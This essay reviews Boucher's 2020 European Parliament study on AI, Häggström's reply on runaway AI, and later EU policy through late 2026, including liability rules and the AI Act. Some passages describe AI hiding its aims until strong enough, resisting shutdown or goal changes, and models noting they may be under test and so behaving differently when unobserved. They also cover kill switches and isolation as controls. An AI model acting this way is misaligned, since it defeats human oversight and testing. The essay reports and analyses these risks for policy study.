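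The last present risk is overuse, which takes two forms. In the first, people give AI work it cannot do, because it seems cleverer than it is. Boucher wrote in 2019 that "AI barely lives up to the loosest definitions of intelligence". In the second, AI does the work well and people lose the ability to do without it. He cites the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people after the automatic flight controls malfunctioned and the pilots could not take over smoothly. He also cites experiments in which people changed a correct decision because a computer gave them wrong advice.

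### Runaway AI and Häggström's reply

Boucher called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems, "not possible with current technology". The programs of 2020 needed far more examples than a person does, and what they learned for one task was of little use for another. He thought they also lacked understanding and human creativity. He drew on the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that human intelligence depends on living in human society, and therefore on having a human body. He thought faster development would not produce AGI without at least one "paradigm shift".

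A footnote qualifies this passage by citing a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2045. It adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom some thought too optimistic about the speed of progress, had expected a program to beat the world champion at Go within a decade, but it took three years.

Boucher described two versions of runaway AI. In one, a machine develops its own aims and hides them until it is strong enough to act. In the other, it follows a careless order to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. He wrote that "Today's AI presents no such risks", but he thought even a very small chance of such an outcome called for some thought and preparation. Extreme scenarios could also help people decide what they wanted from AI. He objected to them mainly when they distracted people from AI that was already affecting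 them. He was just as sceptical of promises that AI would make everyone healthy and free from work, which would need the same technical leap.

Häggström thought the danger deserved much more attention. In his essay in the collection by Bentley and colleagues, he first argues that superintelligence is possible. He reasons that the brain is a physical system that solves many kinds of problems, that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design, and that a computer could in principle simulate a better one. Bentley had told the workshop that superintelligence would never arrive, because in his experience each new algorithm solved only one problem. Häggström replied that the brain was a counterexample. He gave no date, and accepted that superintelligence might take decades or centuries, or never come.

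He then argued that such a machine could be dangerous without any malice. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a foolish one. Yet most goals would give it the same intermediate aims: to stay switched on, gather resources, improve itself and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Pinker had suggested at the workshop that engineers should not build machines with a goal of survival. Häggström answered that a machine built to make paperclips would adopt that goal anyway, because it could not make them if it were switched off. Because it might take decades to give machines safe goals, he wanted the work to start at once.

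Häggström's second argument is more speculative, and he said the theory behind it was open to revision. It assumes a machine that consistently pursues one final goal, which real systems may not do. But he needed only to show the danger was plausible, and Boucher accepted that an unlikely disaster could justify preparation. They differed mostly in how much attention they gave the danger. Boucher's study has eleven sections on current opportunities and challenges and one paragraph on runaway AI.

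Häggström has since become more worried. In Häggström (2024), *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, he still treated both attitudes as distortions of the evidence, but warned that pessimism about international restraint could be self-fulfilling because countries that expect others to race have less reason to hold back. In Häggström (2025), *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk in Swedish, he considered AI the largest and most urgent question facing humanity, ahead of climate change.

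### Boucher's judgements in late 2026

Boucher's forecast about generality has failed. As of December 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, work on advanced mathematics, hold a conversation and control a robot. These models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so much of what Boucher expected only from the third wave has come from the second. The transformer appeared three years before his study, which weakens the case for calling it the paradigm shift he was waiting for. People still disagree about whether such models amount to AGI, but it is hard to deny that they meet the definition in his glossary, which requires intelligence "in a wide range of contexts and problem spaces".

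Bentley was less accurate, since he expected every new kind of problem to need its own specially designed structure. His insistence on exhaustive testing has held up better, because a general system must be tested in far more situations than a number-plate reader.

AI has also proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Boucher had reasoned that it is difficult to call algorithms imaginative because they can only follow precise instructions. His premise was true, in the sense that a program that finds a new proof is still following instructions, but it was a poor basis for predicting what programs would produce.

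Boucher was right that the AI of 2020 could not run out of control, but that is no longer reassuring about today's AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still direct this work, so it is far from a machine that has escaped control, but AI is helping to build its successors. During safety tests, some recent models also generate remarks that they may be in a test. This does not show that they have hidden aims, but it makes good results less reassuring, because a model might behave differently when nothing suggests that it is being tested. Boucher's advice to prepare for unlikely disasters seems to have held up better than his estimate of how distant the technology was.

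His claims about understanding are harder to settle. If understanding means using ideas correctly in new situations, a new proof is strong evidence of it, and his argument from word vectors does not apply to much more complex models. But he also meant that a program that writes about cancer has no experience of illness or fear. A program's success or failure in mathematics is not evidence of whether it has such experience.

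Most of the present-day risks remain. Larger networks are no easier to explain, fake recordings are more convincing, and civilian advances still have military uses. But the balance between the two forms of overuse has changed. Boucher worried most about people trusting machines that were not good enough for the task. This still happens, but as AI becomes more capable, the pilots' problem matters more. People who rarely need to correct a machine may be unable to do so when it goes wrong.

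## Policy options for AI and what the EU did next

In chapter 4 of the 2020 study, Boucher set out measures to address the risks he had described. He sorted them into three groups: regulation and economics, technology, and society and ethics. Each group has seven themes, and each theme has several measures. There are over 100 measures in total, from taxes on digital companies to programming lessons for younger children. Boucher explained that they were options legislators could adapt to particular uses of AI, not "a consolidated set of recommendations".

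A list like this suits a research service whose readers belong to rival parties. The EU's guidelines for lawmaking require officials to compare several options, including doing nothing. A member of Parliament who has heard only about the option a lobbyist prefers can find the alternatives here. Boucher could also include an idea along with the arguments against it, as he did under the heading "(Do not) make AI agents liable".

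The list is less helpful to a legislator who has to choose, because Boucher does not rank the measures, estimate their costs or test whether they work. It includes measures as different as asking programmers to add explanatory comments to their code and banning autonomous weapons. He mentions the EU's aim of €20 billion a year in AI investment but does not estimate the cost of auditing algorithms, which he says could take substantial skills and resources. Some measures also conflict. "Sandboxes" let companies try out risky products that the precautionary principle would keep out of public use. Boucher thinks the two can coexist if the trials are limited in time and place, but he does not say who would set the limits.

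### Measures against dangerous AI

The precautionary principle requires developers to show that a product is safe, whereas without it regulators often have to show that the product is dangerous before they can restrict it. Boucher would apply the principle only to specific uses with serious risks, such as self-driving cars in crowded areas. He gives no drawback, but the principle has an obvious one for today's general-purpose models, because no developer can test every use people will find for them.

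A second measure is to control the pace of AI. Governments could slow the use of existing systems while they study the effects. They could also slow research by allowing only small advances and leaving time after each for experts and the public to judge whether it created new dangers. Boucher notes that people worried about runaway superintelligence had argued similarly that a gradual rise in ability might be easier to manage than a sudden one.

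Moratoriums go further and stop a technology temporarily or permanently. Boucher thought a ban within one jurisdiction could be fairly simple, but an international one would be "fraught with diplomatic and geopolitical difficulties". Developers might continue in secret or move to a country that did not enforce the ban. A ban may also come too late, as with deepfakes, which anyone could make by 2020.

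He also suggested international research and dialogue on self-improving AI and artificial consciousness. The immediate aim was only to ensure that the people who would have to coordinate a response in an emergency already knew each other.

Two technical measures apply to AI systems that are already running. A kill switch stops a system at once, but Boucher calls this a last resort because people may notice the problem too late. "Walled-off" AI has no internet connection or can only answer questions. Developers have since largely chosen not to isolate their systems in this way, and today's leading models routinely browse the web and run programs.

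Other measures would help outsiders find out what companies are doing. Boucher bases his argument for mandatory audits on the car emissions scandal, which showed that inspectors sometimes need to look inside a product as well as test it. The comparison fits better now that some models' outputs mention being tested, but looking inside a neural network reveals much less than reading a car's software.

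Public registers would list the AI systems in high-risk use and who is responsible for each. Whistleblowers would get more protection and new ways to report anonymously, since digital surveillance makes them easier to identify. Boucher gives no drawbacks for either option.

Finally, the EU could set up a dedicated agency. The Commission had said this was unnecessary. Boucher replied that an agency would become "increasingly attractive" if the EU adopted audits, reporting systems and registers, because these would need a body to run them. It would not replace the specialist knowledge of existing bodies.

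### Who pays when a high-risk system causes harm

Suppose an ambulance service uses a machine-learning program to rank emergency calls. The program ranks a stroke as minor, the ambulance arrives an hour late, and the patient never walks again.

Boucher took his liability options from an expert group that had advised the Commission in 2019. Under these options, a court would first identify the operator, which might be the company that runs the program as an online service if it has more control than the ambulance service. The operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable, so the patient would have to show that the ranking caused the injury but not that anyone was careless. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay the patient, and a compensation fund could pay if nobody could identify the responsible party. The manufacturer would be liable for defects in later updates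 under its control. Developers would have to ensure that secure logs existed, and a producer that failed to build in logging could be automatically liable.

The expert group advised against making the program itself liable. A program has no money of its own, so a person or company would have to fund it, and victims might pursue that person or company for any unpaid damages.

The EU has enacted only part of this. In October 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but in 2022 the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive. The patient would still have had to prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the fault had led to the program's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

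The revised Product Liability Directive fills some of the gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects introduced by their updates. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient could sue the program's maker, and a judge could presume a defect if the technology made it too hard to prove. A claim against the ambulance service would still depend on national law. The directive would not help a jobseeker rejected by a biased hiring program, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination.

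The rules on logs and audits are in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adopted in 2024. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies and public bodies that hold the logs must keep them for at least six months. The patient would generally have three years to sue, so an organisation that kept only the minimum could have deleted the evidence before the case began.

National authorities may inspect the documents and training data and, if that is not enough, the source code. The patient has no such right, but can complain to the authority or ask a court to order disclosure. The program may also have gone into use without a check by anyone outside the company, since the Act lets most providers of such systems assess their own compliance.

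### The AI Act in late 2026

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems like the ambulance program and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed in July 2026, postponed both sets of rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

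One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow official standards can presume that they comply with the Act, so they do not have to work out for themselves what its general requirements mean. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Boucher had warned in 2020 that people easily agree on broad principles, but that this agreement can collapse when somebody has to turn the principles into specific rules. Something like this may have happened here, although slow committee work would explain the delay equally well.

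The Omnibus also added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they cover intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Many of the Act's other provisions resemble measures on Boucher's list. High-risk systems must go into an EU database, most of which is public. The EU's whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the Act. Boucher had mentioned a temporary moratorium, whereas the Act bans some uses outright and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they comply before they sell them. This puts part of the burden of proof on providers, as the precautionary principle would. But the Act does not cover military AI, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

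The EU also has something close to Boucher's dedicated agency. The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 , and the office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models since August 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus gave the office new enforcement powers. Boucher was right that new tasks would require a new body, though the office is part of the Commission and so is less independent than an agency would be.

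The study's resemblance to the Act does not show that it influenced the Act, because a common source is enough to explain the resemblance. Boucher took his account of risk-based regulation from the Commission's 2020 white paper, and the Commission based its proposal for the Act on the same paper.

The Act does not limit the pace of research. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they may make each model as capable as they like. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI revived the idea of a limit by proposing that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

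The proposal is similar to Boucher's option of small advances with time for evaluation, though there is no sign that it came from him. It also needs a way to measure an advance, which he did not address. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Without a measure that rivals accept, no one can tell whether a laboratory has kept to the limit.

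### What Boucher argues in his own voice

Boucher ended the study with five messages in which he argued for his own views. The first is that language matters. Because "AI" covers so much, he wanted specialists to stop using the term and use more specific ones, such as "machine learning tools for medical diagnostics". In 2021 he praised the Commission's draft of the AI Act for defining AI by a list of techniques. The final Act dropped the list and defines AI mainly by its ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs. The new definition keeps the law from going out of date with each new technique, but brings back some of the vagueness he disliked.

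The second message is that algorithms are subjective. Boucher concludes that only a fairer society would rid them of bias completely, and that technical fixes may just hide it. He adds that even a low error rate matters at scale. If a face-scanning system is 99.99% accurate and 300,000 innocent people pass through a station each day, it will wrongly flag about 30 of them.

His third message is that AI is a means to an end, and that developers should start from a problem instead of looking for uses for a technique they already have. For example, a self-driving car that only frees its owner from steering leaves traffic as it was, while shared vehicles that took people from door to door could reduce it.

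Fourth, AI might fall short of its promises. Boucher pointed out that people could already see its effects on jobs and privacy, while the benefits to their health, wealth and environment remained intangible. He wanted developers to promise less and attempt more. Better models would not fully resolve his complaint, because it was partly about who benefits from AI.

The fifth message is that "Europe needs to run its own AI race". The slogan is odd because Boucher had criticised the race metaphor three pages earlier. He argued that a race has one finish line and one winner, whereas AI is many technologies that countries use for different purposes. He added that runners have to follow the leader's direction and pace, so countries may copy rivals whose aims they do not share and end up in "a race to the bottom".

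Boucher (2021) expanded on this a year later in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, adding that talk of an "arms race" can make military investment seem necessary when it is a choice. He suggested speaking of an "AI Olympics", with many kinds of achievement, or of "moonshots" like the Apollo programme. Both metaphors still suggest a race, since many Olympic events are races and the United States went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union.

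A more serious objection is that competition constrains Europe whatever people call it. If American and Chinese companies offer better AI, European firms will buy it, and researchers and investors will go where the money is. Boucher's own study provides evidence for this. He explains that a popular service collects more data, improves faster and attracts still more users, which helps the winners in such a market extend their lead. He also notes that Google had bought DeepMind, one of Europe's most successful AI companies.

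Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that supporters of the Omnibus spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only gave Brussels more time.

Boucher could accept most of this. He never denied that countries compete, and his new metaphors were meant to leave room for competition. He argued that Europe should still choose what it wants from AI. Competition makes that choice more expensive, but the choice still matters. However, Europe can only choose options it can afford, and it can't tell which those are from a list that leaves out costs.

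### The study in the Parliament's own papers

The clearest evidence of the study's influence comes from the Parliament's special committee on AI. The committee's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), by the German member Axel Voss, lists both the study and the note on metaphors among its sources. The list is long, so the citation alone proves little, but together with some close wording it is good evidence that the drafters used the study. Boucher called AI an umbrella term for technologies that have "little more in common than their apparent intelligence". The draft calls it an umbrella term for technologies that "often have little more in common than" human-defined objectives and some autonomy. It then describes symbolic AI as the first wave, machine learning as the second and general AI as "speculative".

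Boucher's conclusions sometimes differed from the draft's. He thought even unlikely disasters deserved some preparation. The draft stresses doubts about whether speculative AI is possible, describes the vast majority of current systems as almost or completely free of risk, and calls for public debate to focus more on AI's potential.

The note on metaphors had even less effect on the draft, which calls the global technology race "a fight for survival for the EU" and warns that Europe could become a "digital colony". The committee toned this down in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which refers instead to a "global contest for AI leadership". The report still cites Boucher's note, as one of 15 publications it attributes to EPRS, but nothing shows that the note prompted the change. Members of other parties may have found the first version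 too shrill.

The Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. Reporting on the vote, IEU Monitoring (2022) described the EU as having fallen behind in the "global race for tech leadership".
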